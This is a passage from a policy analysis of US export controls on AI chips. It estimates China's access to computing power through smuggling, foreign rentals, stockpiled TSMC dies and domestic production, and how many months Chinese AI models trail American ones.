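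### TSMC dies and stockpiled memory

American rules have barred TSMC from making Huawei's AI chips since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend chips and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC had apparently produced it for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. In 2025 CSIS, relying on government sources, put the total number of such dies at more than two million. SemiAnalysis put it at nearly three million.

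Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two dies and has about 80% of an H100's peak speed. Two million dies would make a million chips, or 800,000 H100-equivalents, if none failed. Packaging is difficult, and losing a quarter of the chips in the process would reduce the total to 600,000 H100-equivalents.

Each 910C also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had collected about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million chips. Most of these purchases were legal until the December 2024 controls, which Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. The memory and the dies go into the same chips, so a total should count each chip only once.

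Washington has since made another such purchase harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging companies to check advanced orders much more carefully and to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer or packager meets certain conditions. The rule cannot recover the dies that Huawei already has, but once Huawei has used them, it will need Chinese factories to make the replacements.

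### Adding up the leaks

The table gives rough totals for the end of 2025, before the first H200 deliveries.

| Source of computing power | Low (H100-equivalents) | High (H100-equivalents) | How the range is set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 290,000 | 1,600,000 | Epoch AI's 90% range |
| Licensed H20s | 220,000 | 220,000 | Value of imports |
| Chips rented abroad | 190,000 | 900,000 | Megaspeed alone; a tenth of the world's rentable chips |
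| Ascend chips with TSMC dies | 300,000 | 800,000 | Half of the 600,000 assembled so far; all assembled without losses |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **3,520,000** | |

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own production, presumably including the H20s and the Ascends. Adding smuggled and rented chips brings the computing power available to Chinese companies to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in the low case and 3.7 million in the high case. The sources in the table would account for 60% to 95% of that total. The 95% figure is probably too high, because it leaves almost nothing for chips that China bought before the bans or made entirely at home. But even 60% means that Chinese AI depended mostly on foreign chips and dies three years after the first controls.

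Smuggling was probably the largest source up to the end of 2025, with the TSMC dies not far behind. Rented chips matter most for the future, because they were on course to add more in a year than smugglers had in several, and because Chinese companies could use the newest chips without having to get them past customs.

Smuggled chips fall far short of Chinese demand. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A Blackwell server cost over 20 million yuan. Beijing's limits on imports and a worldwide shortage explain part of the increase, but buyers would not pay such prices if smuggled chips were plentiful.

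Leaks on this scale seriously weaken a plan like Amodei's but don't defeat it. They came to between 6% and 22% of the AI computing power in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, divided among many Chinese companies. Belfield's plan is more vulnerable, because 50,000 H100s could reach his threshold in about two months and smugglers have probably brought in 13 times that many. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would fail against even a minor smuggler, since the 1,600 H100s in the ALX Solutions case could exceed it in 18 days.

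### Checking where chips are

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A computer at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, could answer a Singapore server almost at once. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds.

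This would defeat a trick that Allen describes. When smugglers learned of an inspection, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put them on other machines. Those machines could not respond correctly to a challenge meant for the missing chips, even if the copied labels fooled an inspector.

A smuggler could still disconnect a chip from the network so that it never responded to location checks. The missing response would alert the authorities but wouldn't show where the chip had gone, and by then it might be in a Chinese data centre beyond their reach. Location checks would also do nothing about rented chips, which are where their owners say they are. And the checks might make the Chinese government even less willing to admit licensed chips, since it already suspects that American hardware has hidden weaknesses.

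No American law requires these checks yet. Senators were still considering chip-tracking proposals in mid-November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### Restricting remote access

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security released on 16 November 2026 directly restricts the rental business. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also applies across linked data centres, and that the rule can cover chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to such a company. Exporters are expected to keep records of how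 the data centre checks its customers' ownership.

The limit is equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above that limit have 90 days to get a licence. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, although American companies that report on their chips are exempt.

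In a year at 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model in GPT-4's class. A Chinese company could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected providers. That would be a clumsy way to train a frontier model, so the rule may still help considerably to protect a lead. Another gap is the rule's exemption for recommender systems, which choose what users see on shopping sites and social media. ByteDance could legitimately rent thousands of chips for TikTok, and regulators would have to notice if it began training a language model on them.

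The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The bureau now says its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. A data-centre company facing penalties for past rentals could quote the old guidance in court. The House has passed the bill, but it will lapse in early January unless the Senate passes it too.

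### Enforcing the rules that exist

CNAS argues in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that existing laws make it difficult even to collect detailed data on smuggling. More investigators could visit more data centres and follow up more suspicious orders. They would also have to cover the remote-access rule, which requires somebody to find out who really owns a data centre's customers.

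The Megaspeed case shows how slow enforcement can be even when officials have a suspect. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department did not put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List until 23 November 2026. McGuire said the listing would have almost no effect because the department left out a designation that extends the listing to chips made abroad. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate rule already covers advanced Nvidia chips wherever they are made, so the omission matters mainly for weaker ones.

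A lack of staff does not explain that delay. Bessent said the Treasury had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule that the Commerce Department issued. Hiring more investigators at Commerce would achieve little if its leaders did not act on the findings. Host countries can help in ways that Washington cannot. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, and says it will tell the centres not to serve Megaspeed or the six affiliates.

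## China's own chip production and how long dependence will last

Even with perfect enforcement, China would still have the chips it can make itself, and if it could soon make enough good ones, a coalition would lose its leverage. China's progress is hard to judge because Huawei and SMIC publish plans but few results, and much of the news about Chinese factories comes from anonymous sources. The most reliable evidence comes from laboratories that have taken Chinese chips apart and measured them.

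### SMIC's process and Huawei's chips

N+3 is SMIC's most advanced process in mass production. Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí* reports that SemiAnalysis and a partner examined a Huawei phone processor made with it under a microscope. The processor's finest wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres, compared with 36 nanometres in a processor made with Intel's newest process. Its transistor density is less impressive. SemiAnalysis estimates it at about 113 million per square millimetre, slightly better than TSMC's 6-nanometre process. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use a TSMC process about twice as dense, and Epoch AI's report on Huawei's chips expects TSMC to keep that advantage through 2030.

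These measurements don't show SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, because laboratories only get chips that were good enough to sell. American Compass cites industry experts who put the yield at 30% to 50%, compared with more than 90% in allied countries' factories, but warns that reliable estimates are hard to find.

Yield falls quickly as dies get larger. If defects land at random on a wafer, the share of dies with no defects is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. Epoch AI uses the example of a Huawei phone die of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those work, D is about 0.26. At that rate, about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, and 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies.

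Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of them. The Ascend 950, its chip for 2026, depends much more on SMIC, and Huawei has shrunk its two dies to about 400 square millimetres each, probably because of yield, according to Epoch AI. The smaller dies make the 950 about half as fast as an H100, whereas the 910C is about 80% as fast. However, the 950 can use low-precision number formats that the 910C does not support.

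Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two chip generations, ending with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process would increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which make failures more likely. If Huawei succeeds, the 970 will come close to Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024.

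Huawei's longer-term plan relies on LogicFolding, a technique that stacks one layer of transistors on another. In May 2026 the company said this would give its chips the density of a 1.4-nanometre process within five years, but TechCentral's *Huawei claims chip design breakthrough* notes that Huawei provided no independent performance data. The first phone chips to use the technique are now in mass production, and Huawei claims in Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* that they have 53.5% more transistors per unit area than before.

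A phone chip is an easy test of chip stacking because it is small and gives off little heat. A two-layer stack works only if both dies work. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from phone dies would work, but only about 1% of those made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend AI chip until 2030.

### CXMT's high-bandwidth memory

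Memory is a more urgent problem for Huawei than transistors. Tom's Hardware's November survey, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, concludes that no Chinese company can yet make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume.

CXMT is the Chinese company closest to producing advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It has sent samples of HBM3E, an advanced generation, to several Chinese chip designers, and one person familiar with its plans expected limited production to begin before the end of the year. According to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips meet specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's chips performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. Samsung is already selling HBM4, the generation after HBM3E.

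CXMT is going ahead at these yields because its customers are desperate. Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% as memory has become more expensive. CXMT can also afford the waste, having made a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But it earned a gross margin of about 85% on its main business in the first half of the year, so it probably gives up a lot of easy profit on each wafer it moves from ordinary memory to HBM.

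Company claims about memory need particular care. CXMT says its latest process prints features of about 12 nanometres, but TechInsights has not yet analysed that process. The smallest features it has measured, on CXMT's previous generation, are 14.8 nanometres. Huawei says the Ascend 950PR, the first version of the 950, carries HBM that Huawei designed itself, but it doesn't name the manufacturer. Epoch AI doubts that this memory is HBM. It delivers data only half as fast as the 910C's memory, and in what appears to be a photograph of the chip, it sits too far from the processor for HBM. It is probably closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in quantity.

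### How many AI chips Huawei could make in 2026

Analysts estimate output in two steps. They first work out how many chips the supply of working dies would allow:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

They then check how many of those chips could get memory. The smaller number is the estimate.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. It thought that Ascend dies would need at most 20,000 of them. For a year in which SMIC used all 20,000 for the Ascend 950, the calculation would go as follows:

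1. 20,000 wafers a month is 240,000 a year.
2. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, allowing for waste at the round edge. That gives 33.6 million dies.
3. At a yield of 40%, the middle of the experts' range, 13.4 million of them work.
4. Each chip needs two dies, so there are enough for 6.7 million chips.
5. If a fifth of those fail in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes for the 910C, 5.4 million are left.

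Huawei cannot get memory for anything like that many. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each source of memory could support in 2026:

| Source of memory | Chip | Number of chips | Speed of each (H100 = 1) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM left from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 0.8 | 340,000 |
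| HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | | **880,000** |

Huawei's output is therefore about 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. SMIC would need only about 4,000 wafers a month to make the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table.

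Changing SMIC's yield does not change the result, because memory would limit output to 1.5 million either way. A 30% yield would provide enough dies for 4 million chips, and a 50% yield would provide enough for 6.7 million. Output depends heavily on memory supply, and would fall to 500,000 H100-equivalents if Huawei had not designed a version of the 950 that does without scarce HBM.

The timing of CXMT's expansion matters nearly as much. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its planned HBM capacity only at the end of each year, and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. Without these two assumptions, the number of chips with Chinese HBM would be four times as high, nearly a million instead of the 240,000 in the table, and total output would rise to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The autumn's news suggests that even 240,000 is too high, since CXMT was only about to begin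 limited production of HBM3E and nobody has confirmed that XMC is producing HBM. Without those 240,000 chips, the total would be 760,000 H100-equivalents.

Other figures for 2026 differ widely. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cited anonymous sources on an earlier internal plan for up to 1.6 million dies, including some already in stock, which would be enough for at most 800,000 two-die chips. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis predicted 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs for 2026 because it expected HBM to run short. HBM did run short, but much of Huawei's expected output now comes from a chip designed to work without it.

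Memory should become less of a constraint later in the decade. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. According to Epoch AI's analysis, the weakness of each Ascend chip will matter more by then. Huawei could use its memory better by putting more silicon in each chip, but SMIC's wafer output might then become the limit, and SMIC's yield would start to matter.

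### The foreign machines in Chinese factories

SMIC makes its advanced chips with foreign equipment, much of it bought while the controls were being tightened. China took 70% of the DUV machines that ASML sold in 2024, according to a congressional investigation cited by American Compass. Between 2022 and 2024, five Chinese companies already under some American restriction were among the top customers of every major toolmaker. The US government often approved such sales. Early in 2024 CXMT began buying equipment for HBM, and Applied Materials and Lam Research received licences to supply it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. The US government restricted HBM itself that December.

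ASML still services equipment in China, and CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) reports that experts think China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running without this service. A bill before Congress would forbid servicing machines at advanced Chinese factories. The factories also need a steady supply of materials, and Chinese companies have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coating used in immersion lithography (James, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, 2026). A ban on the coating might therefore hurt China sooner than a ban on new machines, unless China has stockpiled the coating.

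China can still easily buy other equipment. LogicFolding depends on machines that bond two dies together, copper to copper. The leading suppliers, EV Group of Austria and Besi of the Netherlands, can sell these machines to China without restriction. Chinese customers made up 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year. However, existing controls do cover the American tools that fill the vertical connections between layers, and Huawei would need those tools for stacks of three or more layers.

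**DUV lowers yield and volume.** Without EUV, SMIC probably exposes each of its chips' finest layers at least four times. Each wafer then spends at least four times as long in the machine for that layer, so a factory needs more machines to make the same number of chips.

Every exposure also has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres, and each one can ruin a die. If a chip needed 30 extra exposures and each spoiled 1% of the dies, the factory would lose about a quarter of them (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). An anonymous industry expert in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США* says that chips made this way cost several times as much as competitors' EUV chips.

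SMIC also makes chips more slowly than TSMC. According to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. SMIC's engineers therefore improve the process more slowly, because they wait longer to see the results of each change.

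### Chinese lithography machines

China has found lithography the hardest part of the supply chain to replace. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company, had begun producing immersion DUV machines (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, The Straits Times). The Information, which broke the story, reported plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong. Reuters' source said the machine needs more testing and is still far from matching ASML's.

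ASML plans to ship about 130 immersion machines this year, so 20 Chinese machines would equal about 15% of its output even if they worked as well as ASML's. JPMorgan's analysts doubt that they do. *중국 다음 굴기는 EUV...'中 맨해튼 프로젝트' 재조명* reports their view that building a few machines is very different from building ones that stay accurate, fast and reliable over thousands of production runs. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML* reports that some critical parts of the Chinese machines still come from Japan, and that delays at Chinese suppliers are holding back this year's production. Japan could therefore slow the project by restricting those parts.

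Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's best-known lithography company, makes stronger claims. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports the company's claim that more than 90% of the key components in its machines for printing wafers come from China. Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* reports its claim that the machines have processed more than 10 million wafers at leading Chinese factories. No outsider appears to have checked these figures. The model SMEE was exhibiting is a dry machine, which cannot print patterns as fine as an immersion machine.

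In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. According to Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the team includes former ASML engineers, who reverse-engineered the company's machines and reused parts from old ones. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. Its optics are a major obstacle, because Chinese institutes cannot yet match the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

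A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate EUV light source in October 2026. It produces 15 watts, and the company claims that 90% of it is Chinese. The light's power limits how many wafers a machine can print in an hour. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) names power and long-term stability as major engineering challenges. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) finds China far behind ASML.

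### When dependence could end

China could end one kind of dependence on foreign suppliers long before the others. It might make enough chips for a single frontier training run, make enough for wide use by Chinese companies and the public, or make advanced chips without foreign tools. The table gives dated forecasts for each.

| Milestone | Forecast | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Enough chips for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 2026 or 2027 | Calculated from Epoch AI's output estimates |
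| Enough chips for wide use | About 2029 or 2030 | Calculated from Epoch AI's output estimates |
| First working chips from a Chinese EUV machine | 2028 | Official target, reported by Jacobs |
| | 2030 | People close to the project, reported by Jacobs |
| Chinese EUV light source in mass production | Late 2029 to late 2031 | Li |
| Commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV | Mid-2030s | AI Futures Project, reported by bin.ua |
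| Viable Chinese scanner for 7-nanometre chips | 2038 | James |

In 2026, Huawei could build enough chips with Chinese HBM for one frontier training run. Epoch AI says that such a run takes tens of thousands of chips, and it expects Huawei to build 240,000 with Chinese HBM that year. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than a month. If CXMT's memory arrives late, China will reach this point in 2027 instead. Larger runs would become possible later. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could build about a million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM in 2028, enough to perform 10²⁷ operations in a month.

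Besides making chips, China has to get them to work together for weeks to train a model. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. By 2025, only 2 of 22 notable Chinese models had reportedly been trained on Chinese chips.

Huawei is trying to make up for its weaker chips by linking thousands of them. It plans to ship a system of 8,192 Ascend chips in the last quarter of 2026. A dozen of these systems would match the peak speed of 50,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. But Huawei has not published figures showing how well distant chips in the system communicate, so it is hard to say how much of that speed a training run could use. China may have enough chips for a frontier training run a year or two before a company can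 use them reliably.

Wide use, by hundreds of millions of people, takes far more chips. Before the new American restrictions, Chinese companies were on course to rent roughly 3 million H100-equivalents abroad in a single year, so making that many a year is a reasonable minimum for wide use. Huawei's output of about a million in 2028 would fall well short.

In a rough scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. The scenario assumes that Chinese factories will process 2 million wafers of ordinary memory and HBM a month by the end of that year, which is optimistic, since some analysts expect 1.4 million. Scaling Huawei's output down in proportion gives 8 to 13 million. That is still several times the minimum, so Huawei would probably pass 3 million a year in 2029 or 2030. It could take longer if SMIC cannot supply enough dies or if Huawei's next chips perform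 worse than expected.

Chips for running finished models might become plentiful sooner. Huawei's output in 2028 would equal 2.8 million H100s when measured by memory speed, which often matters more for that work.

**Production without foreign tools.** Chinese EUV machines might produce chips by 2030, yet China might not have a viable immersion machine, which uses older technology, until 2038. These forecasts look inconsistent partly because they use different standards. A prototype that makes one working chip would meet the official EUV target, whereas a viable machine has to run in a factory every day at a cost its owner can accept.

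They also disagree about how hard the remaining work is. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work for ASML, is sure that China can build an EUV machine because ASML has already shown that it can be done. He thinks only the timing is uncertain. In June 2026, AI Futures Project expected ASML to keep 98.7% of the immersion market. The news about Aishengna came a month later, but five machines that still need testing are weak evidence against a forecast about commercial use. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

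Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. China has often produced a first working example sooner than outsiders expected. ASML's chief executive said in 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV. The Shenzhen team finished its prototype that same year. Huawei also surprised many people in 2023 with a phone that used a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC.

Forecasts of volume production have more often been too optimistic than too pessimistic. The Insider's expert says that SMEE has been promising a 28-nanometre machine "in half a year" for about ten years, and that the most advanced machine it has produced in series is a 90-nanometre one. A report in August 2024 said that CXMT was already mass-producing HBM2, two years early, but Chinese companies still could not make HBM in volume in late 2026. SemiAnalysis's forecast for the Ascend, by contrast, was too low, because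 Huawei found a way around the memory shortage. Given this record, the official EUV target of 2028 may be achievable for a first chip, but factories full of Chinese EUV machines are unlikely before the mid-2030s.

### Do export controls speed up substitution?

ITIF believes that controls have sped up China's efforts to replace American chips. *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, similarly argues that years of restrictions pushed Chinese companies to build an AI industry that needs far less American technology. If so, the controls are shortening the period in which a coalition has any leverage.

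CNAS replies that Beijing chose to build up Chinese chipmaking long before the controls. This was already a goal of its 2015 industrial strategy, Made in China 2025, and the government has since spent tens of billions of dollars on it. CNAS concedes that the controls have "intensified these efforts" but argues that selling equipment to China also helps it become self-sufficient, because Chinese engineers learn from the machines and from the foreigners who service them. Global Times is inconsistent on this point. Its report on SMIC's results cites industry observers who say that the shift to Chinese chips is irreversible whether Washington tightens its controls or relaxes them. If they are right, selling China more chips would not slow the shift.

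The history of each technology is more mixed. SMEE promised better DUV machines for years, but Chinese factories kept buying from ASML because SMEE's worked so badly, according to The Insider's expert. SMIC began testing a Chinese immersion machine only in September 2025, after foreign ones had become harder to get. This supports ITIF's argument. Beijing wanted a Chinese machine all along, but its factories had little reason to use a bad one while they could still buy from ASML.

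The EUV project also seems to be in large part a response to the controls. The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales in 2018, and China began recruiting foreign chip experts in 2019 with signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (about $450,000 to $750,000). The United States also put Huawei on a trade blacklist that year, and Huawei now coordinates the project. Yet the prototype also supports CNAS's argument, since it relies on old ASML parts and on engineers trained at ASML.

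HBM is the clearest case of China acting before a US restriction. CXMT was buying HBM equipment in early 2024 and began developing HBM3E as early as that year, while the United States did not restrict HBM sales to China until December 2024. The restriction can't explain why CXMT started working on HBM, but it probably explains why the company is willing to sell HBM3E when most of what it makes is unusable.

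What Washington withholds also matters. A ban on finished chips sends Nvidia's customers to Huawei, as ITIF warns, but a ban on chipmaking tools makes it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. Banning the chips while selling the tools, as the United States and its allies partly did until recently, gives China both a reason to replace American chips and the means to do it.

The controls have probably brought forward the date when China can do without foreign tools, but greatly reduced the number of advanced chips it can make until then. Suppose China will have its own EUV machines in 2034, but would not have had them until 2038 without the controls. The coalition would have strong leverage until 2034 and much less from then until 2038. That would suit Amodei's plan, which covers the next three to five years, but not Belfield's, which needs the dependence to last for decades.

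## Whether China would overtake a coalition that slowed down

A coalition that slows its own developers uses up its lead over China, so it has to end the slowdown before the lead is gone. Amodei accepts this limit, and Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Researchers also disagree about how large the lead is now, though most of their estimates fall between four and ten months.

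### How many months behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to compare American and Chinese models. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Analysts can also convert a gap in scores into months, because the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6. At that rate, the 7.4-point gap equals about six months of progress, though it is only 5% of the American score. Headlines about parity can therefore mislead. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, but a percentage of a test score doesn't measure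 how long the follower needs to catch up.

The two methods can disagree. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared closed models with open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. The best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026, but they scored 8 points lower, which would be nearly seven months at the usual rate of progress. This is probably because the best score rises in jumps. If the leader gained 8 points last month, a follower that had been level with it is now 8 points behind but only a month late.

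Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap in hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as a Claude model from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a Claude model from nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI compared only open-weight models with the frontier, so its results don't cover China's closed models, and it warns against applying them to other abilities.

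How far behind a Chinese model appears depends heavily on the test. AISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on the short hacking tasks, whereas the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also tested software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning, put it about eight months behind. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the model did worse in the centre's private tests than in DeepSeek's own report. Private tests are probably the better guide, since a company can tune its model to well-known public ones. Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding software flaws calls for similar caution, because it concerns a single public test and, as Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* notes, nobody has independently verified it.

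All these estimates date a model from its public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead, which would bring it to about nine months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Similarly, the think tank IAPS, cited in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, expects China to match Claude Mythos in February 2027, ten months after Anthropic gave it to selected partners. A co-founder of Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, promised a model that matches it by the end of 2026.

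### The American advantage in computing power

A slowdown of seven or nine months would not give safety researchers much time. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could slow down for longer without China overtaking it, because its main advantage is in computing power, where it leads by about nine to one. In Parrack's version of pacing, companies would run frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute they use for it, and would keep deploying AI as before.

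Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 give a similar ratio, with five American companies holding about 11 million H100-equivalents and China about 1.2 million. Counting smuggled and rented chips would lower the ratio to between three and seven to one, so the American advantage depends partly on enforcement.

Like Anthropic, Parrack expects the compute advantage to matter more as AI takes over AI research, since more chips can then run more AI researchers. But research does not speed up in proportion to compute, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast. Those numbers fit a rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute (√3.5 ≈ 1.9). Under that rule, the American company could match its rival's speed with 29% of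 its compute and spend the rest on safety and security. If it instead used twice its rival's compute on research, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast.

The argument works for a cap on total research compute, but much less well for the speed limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants. Suppose using AIs as researchers triples a company's research speed, and American law forbids it. The American company would work at 1.9 times its Chinese rival's original speed, but the rival would now work at three times that speed. China would then be doing research over 50% faster with less than a third of the compute.

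Parrack also counts the chips left over for using AI. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for everything else. It could run several AI defenders against each Chinese attacker. But having more defenders may not make up for using a weaker model. In Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman says that the second-best model may not work in cybersecurity and espionage, although most of the economy can manage with one well short of the best.

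Parrack suggests that slower, steadier work could also prevent some delays, such as the weeks or months OpenAI lost in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. That is plausible, but the time saved would offset only a small part of a year-long slowdown.

### Turning compute into months

If the compute behind frontier models grows at a steady rate, a ratio between two countries can be read as a delay:

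lead in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth)

If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a ninefold advantage equals a lead of log 9 ÷ log 5 = 1.37 years, or about 16 months. If American companies halved their compute, they would lose log 2 ÷ log 5 = 0.43 years, or about 5 months, and would still be 11 months ahead.

American companies would lose those five months only once, provided that the remaining compute kept growing fivefold a year. Under a fixed ceiling on compute, they would lose a month of their lead every month, and a ninefold advantage would be gone in 16 months.

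The calculation assumes that each country can use all its chips for the race, but many companies share those chips and use much of the stock to serve customers. Estimates of the ratio also vary widely depending on what they compare. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, without adjusting for the higher speed of American chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the two countries' shares of total compute at 77% and 12%. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, both compare the countries' top laboratories. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports Lin's estimate.

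| Estimate | What it compares | Ratio | Lead at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips | 3.1 | 8 months |
| Parrack | One leading company in each country | 3.5 | 9 months |
| RAND | National compute | 6.4 | 14 months |
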